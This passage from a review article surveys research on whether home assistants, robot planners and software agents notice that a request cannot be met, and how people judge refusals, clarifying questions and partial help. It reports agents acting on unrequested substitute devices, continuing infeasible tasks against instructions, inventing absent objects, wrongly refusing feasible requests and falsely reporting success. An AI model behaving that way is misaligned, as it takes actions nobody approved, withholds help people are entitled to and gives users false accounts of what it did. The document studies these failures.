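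They also suggest a way to detect the problem. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have recommended that same order. The two should nearly always match. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Overall, they advise erring on the side of obedience until models of people improve.

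In this model, the robot can carry out every order it is given, so the model doesn't cover the request to "make it properly dark" at noon. The agent can't obey that request, and anything it does will depart from it. The same caution supports the stricter rule for substitute actions, because an agent can be wrong about the person without noticing.

### Facts the sums depend on

Finding the best response for real homes will take measurements rather than more arithmetic. The 8 for the blind applies only if the agent realises that the lamp won't be enough, because otherwise it has nothing to report. It also depends on how many people get up and draw the blind once they know, and how many can't. The threshold of 1.33 means little until somebody measures how much people mind an unrequested change compared with a question or a refusal, and whether they mind the fifth question more than the first.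 If the agent may look for other ways to darken the room, the calculation must also include the chance that it will find one and the harm it could do while searching.

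## Whether agents notice that a request cannot be met

An agent can't report a limit that it hasn't noticed. If the assistant in the bright room believes that dimming the lamp will solve the problem, it will dim the lamp and say that it has done what the person asked. Whether its designer wants it to decline, ask or do what it can, an agent must first notice that it can't fully meet the request. Researchers have tested this ability in home assistants, robots and software agents.

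Few of these tests measure detection alone. To pass, an agent usually has to notice the obstacle and respond as the test's designers think it should. An agent can also score well without noticing anything, by refusing most requests.

### Devices that are missing

A missing device should be the easiest obstacle to detect, because the agent can look for it in the registry. *HomeBench* tests this in 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. The prompt lists every device's current settings and the commands it accepts. The model replies with commands, or with an error for anything that doesn't exist.

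GPT-4o rejected 79.1 percent of the invalid commands that concerned a single device, but it scored 0.0 percent when a user asked for several things at once and none was possible. The scoring explains much of the second result. A reply succeeds only if every operation in it is right, and the benchmark requires a separate error for each device. If someone asks for three devices that the home lacks, a model that replies with one error for the whole request fails even though it noticed a problem.

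A second measure gives partial credit. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's operations that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the required operations that the model produced:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The test contains 97 of these wholly invalid requests, with 2.3 devices each on average. A model that answered each request with a single error message, instead of one per device, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.43, giving an $F_1$ of about 61 percent and a success rate of zero. GPT-4o had an $F_1$ of 55.2 percent and a success rate of zero, so it may often have detected the problem but reported it in the wrong format. Its success rate rose to 61.9 percent when the prompt included four worked examples, which fits this explanation.

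Seo and colleagues found that agents also do well in SimuHome when a user names a device that isn't there. They ran 18 models on their benchmark of 600 episodes, half of them infeasible. The infeasible requests involve missing devices, devices at their limit, or conflicting times. The table gives three models' success rates on these requests, in percent, with 50 episodes in each row.

| Infeasible request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
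|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a missing device | 82 | 78 | 94 |
| Command for a missing device | 88 | 72 | 92 |
| Complaint about the room | 44 | 56 | 50 |
| Schedule with conflicting times | 12 | 94 | 100 |
| Schedule that misjudges when a device will finish | 34 | 76 | 92 |
| Impossible deadline for several devices | 32 | 50 | 44 |

To reject a command for a missing humidifier, the agent only has to fetch the list of devices in the room and see that no humidifier is on it.

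### Complaints that the devices can't resolve

The complaints are the requests most like the bright room, and no model did well on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score of the 18 models, passing 28 episodes (56 percent). GPT-5.1 passed 25 (50 percent), which is too close to rank the two. But GPT-5.1 passed 92 percent of commands, and that gap is much too large to be chance. It also handled 80 percent of the complaints that the devices could resolve, so it generally understood what people were complaining about.

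A complaint does not name a device for the agent to look up. If someone says that the living room feels like a sauna, the agent can conclude that the request cannot be met only after it has found every device that could cool the room and checked that each is already set to its limit.

An agent can score low even when it usually notices the obstacle. GPT-4.1 failed 28 of the 50 infeasible complaints, but Seo and colleagues found that it had missed the problem in only five of them. In the other 23, it noticed the problem but responded badly. It therefore detected the problem in 45 of the 50 cases, or 90 percent, about twice its score. With conflicting times, however, 40 of its 44 failures came from missing the conflict.

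SimuHome gives an example of a bad response in which GPT-4.1 ran the living-room heat pump to warm a cold kitchen. This is certainly an error in the simulator, because only the devices in a room affect its temperature. In a real home with the door open, the living-room heat pump might warm the kitchen a little, and a helpful person might sensibly propose it as a substitute: "There's no heater in the kitchen, but I could run the one in the living room if you leave the door open." GPT-4.1 ran the heat pump without proposing it first.

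Seo and colleagues describe this type of error as operating other devices arbitrarily or ignoring the request instead of telling the user that it is impossible. They don't report whether GPT-4.1 gave an honest explanation in any of the 23 cases. An agent that tried something else and told the user might have been graded a failure, just like one that said nothing. Supporters of partial action would want to count these cases separately.

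The category is also broader than its definition. Seo and colleagues define it as complaints where the relevant devices are already at maximum capacity. But their printed sample is about a chilly office whose heat pump is missing, and their software has a separate judging prompt for complaints about missing devices. They don't score the two kinds of complaint separately, so we can't tell how often agents notice that a device is present but too weak.

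Even a test set containing only devices at their limit would differ from the case of the bright room with the lamp on. In that room, turning the lamp down can still remove 250 lux, so an agent that checks only whether anything is left to adjust will find the lamp and carry on. To catch this mistake, a test needs episodes in which the devices can move the room in the right direction but not far enough. SimuHome's light equation could easily produce such episodes if each one also had a target, such as 300 lux.

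### What robots assume

A robot often has to judge from a camera image whether it can meet a request, without a list of what is around it. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* tests language models as robot planners with the RoboAbstention benchmark. Each model receives a photograph and an instruction and describes what it would do as the robot.

The benchmark's designers took 1,250 images from five collections of robot data and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the objects in each, including their size and state. Fixed rules then picked out possible problems, such as an object too large for a container, and templates turned these into 6,069 instructions. The robot shouldn't carry out any of them as given. The table shows how often, on average, the six models did not go ahead in each of the eight categories.

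| Problem | Example | Instructions | Held back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object not there | Fetch a rubber duck when none is visible | 1,250 | 41.3 |
| Unknown preference | Hand over the user's favourite drink | 242 | 25.0 |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7 |
| Missing capability | Find out whether an orange smells bad | 1,067 | 17.9 |
| Missing detail | Move "that" over "there" | 1,246 | 12.0 |
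| False assumption | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 11.6 |
| Physical impossibility | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 9.3 |
| Several matching objects | Move the wooden block when there are several | 420 | 2.6 |

Overall, Qwen 3.5 27B held back least often, at 9.2 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash most often, at 39.0 percent. GPT-5.4 held back 12.9 percent of the time, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, 16.5 percent. Physical impossibility is the closest category to a lamp that can't cancel the sun, though its 50 instructions all concern objects that don't fit. The six models recognised physical impossibility in only 28 of 300 attempts.

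When GPT-5.4 should have held back but didn't, it usually guessed. In 964 cases it chose one of several possible targets without asking, and in 430 it made up an object that wasn't in the image. In another 188 it planned to test an object by touch, such as by squeezing it to see whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch.

Some of these failures wouldn't matter in a household. If the wooden blocks are interchangeable, moving the nearest one is probably better than asking which, so 2.6 percent may not be a bad result. In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 planned to search for something it couldn't see and then pick it up. Searching is reasonable if, for example, a missing note could be under the newspaper. A robot that can move around also has to decide how long to look. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* mentions VLN-NF, a navigation benchmark in which the agent must decide when to report that its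 target can't be found. A robot that reports this after checking one room has given up too early, but a test that uses a single photograph can't detect that mistake.

The scoring also groups responses that are distinct under the three views. A judging model counts refusals, clarifying questions, some plans to check first, and offers to do something else as abstention. The 39.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore doesn't show how often it declined and how often it asked.

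### Robots that always move

In many robots, a second model below the planner controls the arm. This model, called a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six of these policies in a simulated kitchen where the robot could do ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. They counted a robot as holding still if it touched nothing, completed no task and moved its arm less than 5 centimetres.

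When given an empty instruction, all six policies moved in every one of 200 episodes. Five of them completed one of the kitchen tasks in 30.5 to 94.0 percent of episodes.

Jang and colleagues gave two of the policies, both versions of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, infeasible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither policy ever held still, and they completed some unrelated task in 61.0 and 73.0 percent of the episodes. The same policies completed 92.5 and 96.0 percent of feasible instructions, so the instruction affected which task they did but not whether they did one.

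The policy moves the arm even when the robot can't do what was asked, because every demonstration in its training data starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed it. The data contains no example in which the right response is to stay still. A home robot with such a policy needs a higher-level system to check whether a request is feasible before the policy receives it.

### Stopping late

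Software agents face a similar problem when they lack a tool for part of a job. An agent that books travel, for instance, may find flights and compare prices before discovering that it can't pay. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, found a way to create such tasks automatically. They ran three strong models on 2,327 ordinary tasks and recorded which tools each one used when it succeeded. If $S_i^{(j)}$ is the set of tools that model $j$ used to solve task $i$, the critical tools are those that every successful model used:

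$$C_i = \bigcap_j S_i^{(j)}$$

They then removed these from the tools available for the task, which produced 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. When people checked a sample of 283, they agreed in 94.7 percent of cases. Most of the remaining errors with a clear cause arose because another tool could replace the missing one, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

Cheng and colleagues prompted every agent to judge first whether the task was feasible, to reply with "STOP" if a tool was missing, and not to try workarounds. They measured the false continue rate, the share of infeasible tasks that the agent continued with. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of the nine models, at 23.5 percent, and the small Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, at 73.9 percent.

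Carrying on is expensive. GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens (the units of text that models read and write) when it stopped early and about 6,000 when it continued until it failed. Across the nine models, late failures cost 2.3 to 5 times as much as early stops. With a false continue rate $f$, the average cost of an infeasible task is

$$(1-f)\,c_{\text{stop}} + f\,c_{\text{fail}}$$

GPT-5.5 averages roughly 0.765 × 1,300 + 0.235 × 6,000 ≈ 2,400 tokens, so perfect detection would save nearly half. Qwen3.5-9B averages about 7,000 tokens, compared with 1,800 if it always stopped early.

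When an agent in a home attempts a request it cannot complete, the tokens it uses matter less than the changes it has already made. Suppose someone asks it to close the curtains, turn off the lights and start the projector. If it discovers only after the first two steps that there is no projector, it has already darkened the room for no reason.

The false continue rate may exaggerate the problem, since an agent can recognise a limit without stopping in the expected way. The largest Qwen model was marked down for sometimes suggesting outside services to the user when it should have stopped. But a good refusal should offer alternatives, as when a home assistant suggests pulling the blind by hand. Cheng and colleagues also say that agents often gave correct answers to the impossible tasks, perhaps from memory of published test questions. However, their counts of these correct answers are identical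 to their counts of all false continuations, so readers can't tell from them how many answers were right.

### Thinking longer and planning first

In SimuHome, the two models in the table that reason at length before answering recognised nearly all of the schedules with conflicting times, while GPT-4.1 recognised only 12 percent. They had no clear advantage on infeasible complaints. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Seo and colleagues list among the models without extended reasoning, scored 54 percent on these, between the two reasoning models. The reasoning was also slow. GPT-5.1 took an average of 100 seconds to deal with an infeasible complaint, compared with 20 for GPT-4.1.

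*The Yes-Man Syndrome* tests GPT-5.4 Mini at four levels of reasoning. The model held back on 14.2 percent of instructions with no reasoning, 14.8 percent at the low level, 11.6 percent at medium and 9.8 percent at high. For instructions involving objects that weren't in the picture, the rate fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percent. The paper suggests that the model may use the extra reasoning to construct a plausible plan or a workaround.

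Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the false continue rate of two mid-sized Qwen models by 14.6 percentage points each, to 61.1 and 57.8 percent, but raised the largest model's rate from 40.0 to 44.7 percent.

The kind of obstacle may explain some of this. An agent can find a conflict between two times by arithmetic, which it is more likely to get right if it works through the steps. When a mug is missing from a photograph, there is nothing to calculate, and a longer chain of thought gives the agent more chances to imagine where the mug might be. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

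The content of an agent's reasoning may matter more than its length. Cheng and colleagues also tested pairs of models, in which a planner first works out which capabilities the task requires and an executor then uses the tools. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued with 57.8 percent of infeasible tasks when it worked alone. When it served as the planner and GPT-OSS-120B as the executor, the rate was 2.6 percent. The rate depended heavily on the choice of planner and little on the choice of executor.

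A home assistant could do the same if its planner describes the requirement precisely. If the planner writes "a device that reduces light", the lamp qualifies and the assistant goes ahead, but if it writes "a device that can remove 650 lux", the lamp's 250 lux is clearly too little. The pairs attempted only infeasible tasks, though, so nobody knows how many feasible ones such a cautious planner would have turned down.

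### Telling agents that they may hold back

The standard prompt in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* asks the model to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task, without mentioning that the robot may decline. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, the paper also tests three additions to the prompt: a policy that calls abstention a valid response and lists when to use it, worked examples, and both together.

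| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With a policy on holding back | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The models could evidently recognise most of these problems once they knew to look for them. But the policy names the same kinds of problem as the benchmark, and the examples include one from each category. A robot in a home will meet obstacles that the policy doesn't name.

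The more serious gap is that every instruction in the test calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would get full marks. The examples in the prompt include one feasible request, to pick up a blue sponge, but the paper reports no test of whether the more cautious robots would still carry out feasible requests.

The combined prompt's benefit could be cancelled if it also makes the robot refuse more feasible instructions. Suppose one in ten instructions in a home is infeasible. Out of 1,000 instructions, the prompt would make the Gemini robot hold back on about 75 more of the 100 infeasible ones. If it also made the robot refuse 75 more of the 900 feasible ones, or about 8 percent, there would be no net gain, assuming both mistakes are equally bad. An increase of that size seems quite possible for a prompt that raises abstention this sharply.

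Instructions to stop worked better on the software agents than on the robot policies. The software agents were clearly told to stop when a tool was missing, but even the best ignored this on almost a quarter of the infeasible tasks. Jang and colleagues began the robot policies' instructions with a warning to stay still unless the instruction contained a task, and none of the six policies ever stayed still. For one of them, SmolVLA, the warning also cut the success rate on ordinary instructions from 75.5 to 1.0 percent. A policy of this type seems to use the warning to choose a task rather than to decide whether to start.

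### Training agents to refuse

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, can teach an agent to reject requests of a familiar form. In *HomeBench*, the small model Qwen2.5-7B initially rejected none of the invalid single-device commands. After fine-tuning on the benchmark's training set, it handled more than 80 percent of them correctly. It did about as well with beds and pet feeders, which weren't in the training set. It also improved on valid commands, so it hadn't merely learned to refuse. Of the requests that mixed valid and invalid parts, it still got fewer than 70 percent completely right.

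In SimuHome, how much training helped depended on why the request could not be met. Seo and colleagues trained two models on 204 episodes that GPT-5.1 had solved. The models improved by 26 and 22 percentage points on questions about missing devices, but by only 8 and 2 points on infeasible complaints, to 18 and 32 percent. The training had evidently taught them to check the device list and decline if the name was missing, which is little help with a complaint.

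Robot policies show the same limit more clearly. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T three times, from different random starting points, on data in which 15 percent of the instructions were replaced by blanks, vague sentences or random letters, with holding still as the correct response. The resulting policies completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes with an empty, vague or nonsensical instruction, whereas a version without this training completed tasks in more than 60 percent of such episodes. They also followed real instructions as well as before. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three moved every time and completed some other task in 66 to 70 percent of episodes, slightly more than the version without the training. They had learned to recognize text that isn't an instruction, but a request to pick up an absent object still reads like a normal instruction.

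Training examples for the bright room would need to come in pairs with identical wording. "It's too bright in here" should lead to a dimmed lamp at dusk and to an explanation about the window at noon. The model then can't judge from the wording whether the request is feasible, so it has to learn to compare the lamp with the daylight.

### When the agent refuses too much

One of the *HomeBench* experiments unintentionally shows how easily a test can reward refusal. To shorten the prompt, the researchers gave the model only the rooms that seemed relevant to the request, but the search for those rooms returned nothing useful for about three quarters of the single-device commands. The model then did worse on valid commands but better on invalid ones, because it couldn't find the devices in either case and "error" happened to be the right answer to the invalid commands.

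An agent that refuses every task can sometimes outscore the models tested. Cheng and colleagues use a single score for feasible and infeasible tasks, counting an agent as correct if it completes a feasible task or stops on an infeasible one. One of their four task sets, τ-bench, has 165 feasible and 107 infeasible customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. An agent that always stopped would score 39.3 percent (107/272) on this set, while the best of the nine models working alone scored 37.1 percent.

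In *HomeBench*, GPT-4o with examples in its prompt wrongly rejected 805 of 6,187 valid single-device commands (13.0 percent) and failed to reject 873 of 6,765 invalid ones (12.9 percent). In one of the wrong rejections, it treated a light as unusable because the light was switched off. Since the two error rates were almost equal and slightly more than half of the commands were invalid, 88 percent of its rejections were correct.

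That last figure would be much lower in a home where most requests are feasible. Suppose again that one request in ten is infeasible. With the same error rates, out of 1,000 requests, GPT-4o would correctly reject 87 of the 100 infeasible ones and wrongly reject 117 of the 900 feasible ones, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the other models in these tests all have successors, so the scores are better evidence of how agents go wrong than of how often the latest ones do. But the arithmetic of refusals applies to any agent. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are infeasible and the agent correctly refuses 90 of them. For 90 percent of its refusals to be right, it can wrongly refuse at most 10 of the 900 feasible requests, or about 1.1 percent. Few of the tests report the rate of wrong refusals, which a designer would need to check whether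 an agent stays within that limit.

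## How people judge refusals, questions and partial help

Those sums treat a wrong refusal and a wrong action as equally bad, but people who live with an assistant may mind one much more than the other. The survey in *Sasha* gives some idea of which they mind more. Twenty adults of widely varying ages rated the plans that GPT-4, without the clarifying step, had made for the 40 test commands in each of the three simulated homes. The first home had lights, the second added climate control and entertainment, and the third also had security devices, a robot vacuum and some appliances. Five people rated each of the 120 plans on a five-point scale from "very unsatisfied" to "very satisfied" and gave their reasons.

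Three researchers sorted the reasons for the 325 ratings below the top mark into seven kinds of failure. Some plans left out a useful device or included a needless one, and others chose a bad setting, sensor or trigger. Raters gave the lowest scores to plans that used an irrelevant device when the home had nothing suitable. For example, when asked to stop cleaning after sunset in a home without a cleaning robot, GPT-4 planned to send the command to a smart speaker, and one rater objected that speakers do not clean. Plans that relied on a device the home didn't have got the next lowest scores.

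The paper measures the link between false actions and low ratings with Kendall's tau-b, which compares plans two at a time:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{N_f\,N_r}}$$

$N_f$ is the number of pairs in which exactly one plan is a false action. Of these pairs, $C$ have a higher average rating for the false action than for the other plan, and $D$ have a lower one. $N_r$ is the number of pairs, among all pairs, in which the two plans have different average ratings. The result was −0.42.

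A tau-b of −0.42 is stronger than its distance from −1 suggests, because a yes-or-no property such as being a false action can't get close to −1 here. Of the 120 plans, 19 (about 16 percent) were false actions, so $N_f$ is 19 × 101 = 1,919 out of 7,140 possible pairs. If raters had put every false action below every other plan, tau-b would have been only about −0.52, ignoring ties. A value of −0.42 means that the false action had the lower rating in roughly nine out of ten pairs of a false action and another plan.

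This is good evidence that people dislike pointless actions, but weaker evidence that they like refusals, because the raters didn't compare an action with an honest "I can't" for the same request in the same home.

### A light for the guest

One command in the survey was "let the guest in". In the home with only lights, GPT-4 turned on the light in the entrance. By the paper's definition, this was a false action because no device in the home controlled the door. But one rater was satisfied, since GPT-4 had used the most useful device available. Another was very unsatisfied and thought the home should say it couldn't do the task. A third was neutral and wrote that a light helps the guest enter, "but that's different from letting them in".

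Such disagreement was common, with ratings varying more than average for 40 percent of the plans. A designer who looked only at the guest plan's mediocre average would miss that some people liked the idea and others hated it.

The description that the raters read may have added to the second rater's objection, because it presented the light as a way "to let the guest in" and didn't mention that the door was still shut. The rater may have objected to the light, to the assistant's failure to say that it couldn't open the door, or to both. An assistant could address most of that objection by saying, "I can't open the door. Shall I turn on the hall light for your guest?" The guest will stay outside until somebody goes to the door, so the person needs to hear about the door first, even if asking permission to turn on a light seems fussy.

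Seven participants each tried Sasha in the furnished lab for 30 to 45 minutes. One told it, "My friend threw up in the kitchen," and Sasha turned the kitchen light up to full and started the cleaning robot. The participant thought this was a good idea at first, but then said that such a robot can't clean up vomit and "would just make a mess", and that the system needed to know the limits of its devices. Sasha's clarifying step couldn't have caught this, because it checks only whether a relevant device exists. The robot in the lab was a prop with an indicator light, so it made no mess, and she might have been less forgiving at home.

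The participants gave about one correction for every four commands, which may suggest that people don't mind an assistant that acts first and adjusts later. But the researchers had asked them to comment on Sasha's actions, not its speed. In the paper's other tests, the GPT-4 version took about 15 seconds on average to respond. Someone squinting at a page would probably be less patient with a wrong guess if correcting it meant waiting another 15 seconds.

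### Showing what the robot was trying to do

People can help an agent more easily if they know what it was trying to do and what stopped it. A robot can convey some of this without speaking. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements for a robot that can't finish a physical task, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy. The robot's hand stays on the cup while its elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement that the hand would have made. To find a suitable movement, the software minimises the cost

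$$c = -\sum_b \lVert v_b\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert\,(\cos\theta_b)^k$$

where $w$ is the movement the hand would have made, $v_b$ is the movement of body part $b$, and $\theta_b$ is the angle between the two. A large movement in the right direction gives a low cost. The exponent $k$ sets how much direction matters. With $k=3$, the value in the user studies, an elbow that moves 30 degrees off course earns only 65 percent of the credit it would get for moving the same distance in the right direction. The software also keeps the motion smooth and avoids collisions.

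After two preliminary studies with 60 people each, Kwon and colleagues made the attempt faster than the return movement and had the robot perform it three times. In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot that couldn't complete one of five tasks. Half saw the new movements, and half saw the robot repeat its failing action. When ranking four possible goals, 95 percent of the first group put the right one first, compared with 60 percent of the second. The first group ranked the true cause of the failure 1.98 out of five on average. The second group ranked it 3.02, about what guessing would produce.

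Participants then saw both robots and trusted the one with the new movements more. They were also more willing to help it and to work with it again. In the bright room, that willingness to help would matter a lot, because only the person can pull the blind.

However, both robots were silent. Saying "This cup is too heavy for me" might have worked just as well and taken two seconds, but Kwon and colleagues left combining movement with speech for later work. Their method also applies only when the robot's hand can't move to where it needs to go, so it can't express a failure to see or recognise something. A home assistant can't make such movements, but switching off the lamp partly serves the same purpose, since it shows the person how the assistant understood the complaint. The assistant still has to explain in words why the room remains at 700 lux.

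### After the robot has said "OK"

An agent that accepts a request raises an expectation, so failing afterwards also disappoints the person who asked. *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) tested what a robot can do about that disappointment. Each of 317 people watched a short video of one of two robots and read a story in which Chris, who has an injured knee, asks the robot for a Coke. In the control stories, the robot brings one. In the others, it brings a Sprite, and Chris points out the mistake. The robot then says only "OK", apologises, offers the drink for free, or gives Chris options: it can go back and look again, and Chris can show it a picture of a Coke.

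The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

| What happened | Chris's satisfaction | Chris would use it again | Robot's competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drink | 4.64 | 4.61 | 4.01 |
| Wrong drink, "OK" | 2.16 | 2.66 | 2.99 |
| Wrong drink, apology | 2.46 | 3.06 | 3.27 |
| Wrong drink, free of charge | 2.68 | 2.99 | 3.16 |
| Wrong drink, options | 2.36 | 3.12 | 3.20 |

Only the free drink clearly raised satisfaction, while the apology and the options clearly raised the expectation that Chris would use the robot again. None of the three got Chris a Coke, and none came close to making up for the mistake. Bringing the wrong drink lowered satisfaction by 2.48 points, and making it free raised satisfaction by 0.52, about a fifth of the loss.

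Responses also depended on people's attitudes to service. Those who value a good relationship with whoever serves them responded better to the apology, while those who mainly want efficient service preferred compensation and tended to dislike the options. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because options make more work for the customer. Some people will find an option like "You could pull the blind" helpful, and others will feel that the assistant has handed the job back to them.

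In half of the stories with a mistake, the robot warned at the start: "OK, but it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas." People who read the warning rated the robot higher on competence (3.27, against 3.03 without it) and trust (3.01 against 2.73). The warning made little or no difference to how satisfied they thought Chris would be or whether they thought Chris would use the robot again. An assistant could give a similar warning in the bright room: "I'll turn the lamp off, but the sun will still be strong."

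The warning is the part of this study most relevant to an agent that can recognize its limits. The rest concerns a robot that failed but registered success, which is closer to a false report of success than to a refusal. Participants were also guessing how an imaginary person would feel, and the smallest of the 18 groups had only 14 people.

Rosen Research Review's *When Robots Say Sorry* (2026) describes a more recent study of customers who had met service robots in places such as hotels and airports. Their intentions towards the business were most favourable when the robot itself apologised and offered something of value, such as a discount or voucher. A household assistant has no voucher to give, so its nearest equivalent may be partial help, such as turning off the lamp, but neither study tested this.

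### The wording of a refusal

People also judge a refusal against the reply they might have had instead. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two chatbots' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. He trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from technical refusals, in which the chatbot lacked an ability or information it needed. Ordinary replies won 36 percent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 percent and ethical refusals 8 percent. When paired with an ordinary reply, technical refusals won 13 percent of the time and ethical refusals 4 percent.

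This is weak evidence that people hate refusals of any kind, and so weak support for partial action. When a refusal lost to an ordinary reply, the other chatbot had at least attempted the task, and the task was probably often possible, whereas no assistant could darken the sunny room with a lamp. Votes also don't show whether the winning reply was true, so some refusals that correctly acknowledged missing information may have lost to replies that made it up. The lower score for ethical refusals is a better guide, because it suggests that people accept "I can't" more easily than "I won't". But the two kinds of refusal usually answer different prompts, so this comparison is imperfect too.

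Wording also affected how people judged refusals. Pasch found that users judged refusals less harshly when they were detailed and addressed the subject of the request. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared a brief, unexplained denial with three other styles, in one study of technical limits and another of policy restrictions. Participants found the unexplained denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated a style that diverted them. But diverting the person in the bright room would help only if it meant pointing them to the window blind, not changing the subject.

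Much of the research on how robots should phrase a refusal concerns requests that are wrong rather than impossible. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint on how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot responds with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke that calls the request wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated the harshness of each reply from 0 to 100, with 50 as ideal.

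Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint but about right for the wallet. The mild question suited the hint, and there was weak evidence that it was too soft for the wallet. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the student who wanted a hint. Jackson and colleagues explain this with "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. A moral refusal threatens a person's face because it expresses disapproval of what they want, and the threat should be proportionate to the offence.

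They deliberately left out refusals for inability, so their results don't show how firm a home assistant should be. But if the same principle holds, a person who asks for a darker room has done nothing wrong, and the reply should not imply any blame. "I can't move the blind" would not sound like a reproach, but "You'll have to close the blind yourself" might, especially to someone ill in bed.

*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) treats refusals for inability as uncontroversial, since a robot that attempted tasks beyond its abilities would be a poor teammate. The paper illustrates the benefit by rewriting an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot sent to fetch selenium gets stuck near dangerous gas. In the new version, the robot says beforehand that it doesn't expect to succeed because the charts show volcanic activity in that sector. The engineer then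 sends it to other sectors with selenium.

In one experiment, people told a small robot to knock down towers of cans. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, which it had just built. If other towers were still standing, nearly everyone responded to the protest by sending the robot to one of those instead. If people kept insisting on the red tower, the robot gave in after three repeated requests, but roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before that point.

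That experiment shows that people take a robot's objections seriously, but persistence worked because the robot was able to knock down the tower all along and was only reluctant to do it. An assistant can't control sunlight however often someone asks, so phrasing that physical limit as a preference ("I'd rather leave the room as it is") invites the person to repeat a request that can't succeed.

### What a question implies

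Questions can mislead people too. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student". If the robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?", it seems willing to punch one of them. In earlier studies, people who had watched such exchanges believed more strongly that the robot would consider the action permissible, and they came to see the action itself as more permissible.

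Jackson and Williams explain the effect with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a conversation expect each other to say what is relevant and ask only for information they need. Nobody asks "which student?" unless the answer matters. By the same reasoning, "How dark would you like it?" suggests that the assistant can make the room as dark as the user wants. Those studies concerned morality, so it is only a plausible guess that a question also changes what people believe about an agent's abilities.

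Jackson and Williams's solution is to have the robot simulate every likely meaning of a request before it says anything. The software discards any meaning that the robot can't or mustn't carry out. If several are left, the robot asks only about those. If one is left, the robot says it assumes the person meant that one, then starts. If none is left, it explains what is wrong with each meaning. Jackson and Williams expect the feasibility check to save time and make robots seem more competent.

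The rule of acting on the only remaining meaning could go wrong in a home. Suppose someone in the living room says "close the blind", only the bedroom blind has a motor, and the assistant considers both blinds possible. It would discard the living-room blind as infeasible, announce that the person must mean the bedroom one, and close that, leaving the person in the sun. Judging by the Sasha survey, people would hate this. The assistant should rule out a meaning because the person is unlikely to have intended it, not just because the assistant can't carry it out.

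### Assistants already in homes

Commercial assistants face the same problems with many more users. *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (Alexander, 2025) announced on October 28 that Google was starting early access in the United States to an assistant based on its Gemini models. Less than a month later, Google corrected a false refusal, according to Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions*. Gemini had been wrongly answering some requests with "I couldn't find any recent news". The same update improved another refusal, so that Gemini correctly tells people when they need to link an account. Some users had also found Gemini less helpful than Google Assistant, which it replaces.

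The fault with the news shows that a polite, specific refusal can still be false. Someone told that there is no recent news has little reason to ask again, whereas a lamp that goes off for no reason is easy to notice. Supporters of declining want people to trust an assistant's statements about its limits, but greater trust makes false statements more harmful.

Longer requests also create more chances of partial failure. In May 2026, Google (2026) upgraded the assistant to Gemini 3.1 and told users that a single request could now cover tasks that had previously taken several commands. If a request has five steps and each works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five will work only about 77 percent of the time. In the other 23 percent, the assistant will have to say which part failed, because replying "Done" would falsely report success.

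Owners use such an assistant for months, but participants in Sasha's test home used it for less than an hour, and Chris's robot fetched only one drink. In the first week, someone may be glad to hear that most of the light is coming through the window and that the assistant can't move the blind. By the tenth sunny afternoon, they know this and the explanation is a nuisance. Ratings from one short session can't show when that happens, but the assistant could watch for it. If the person usually interrupts the explanation or is already on the way to the window, "The lamp's off" is probably enough.

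## When an agent should stop looking for another way

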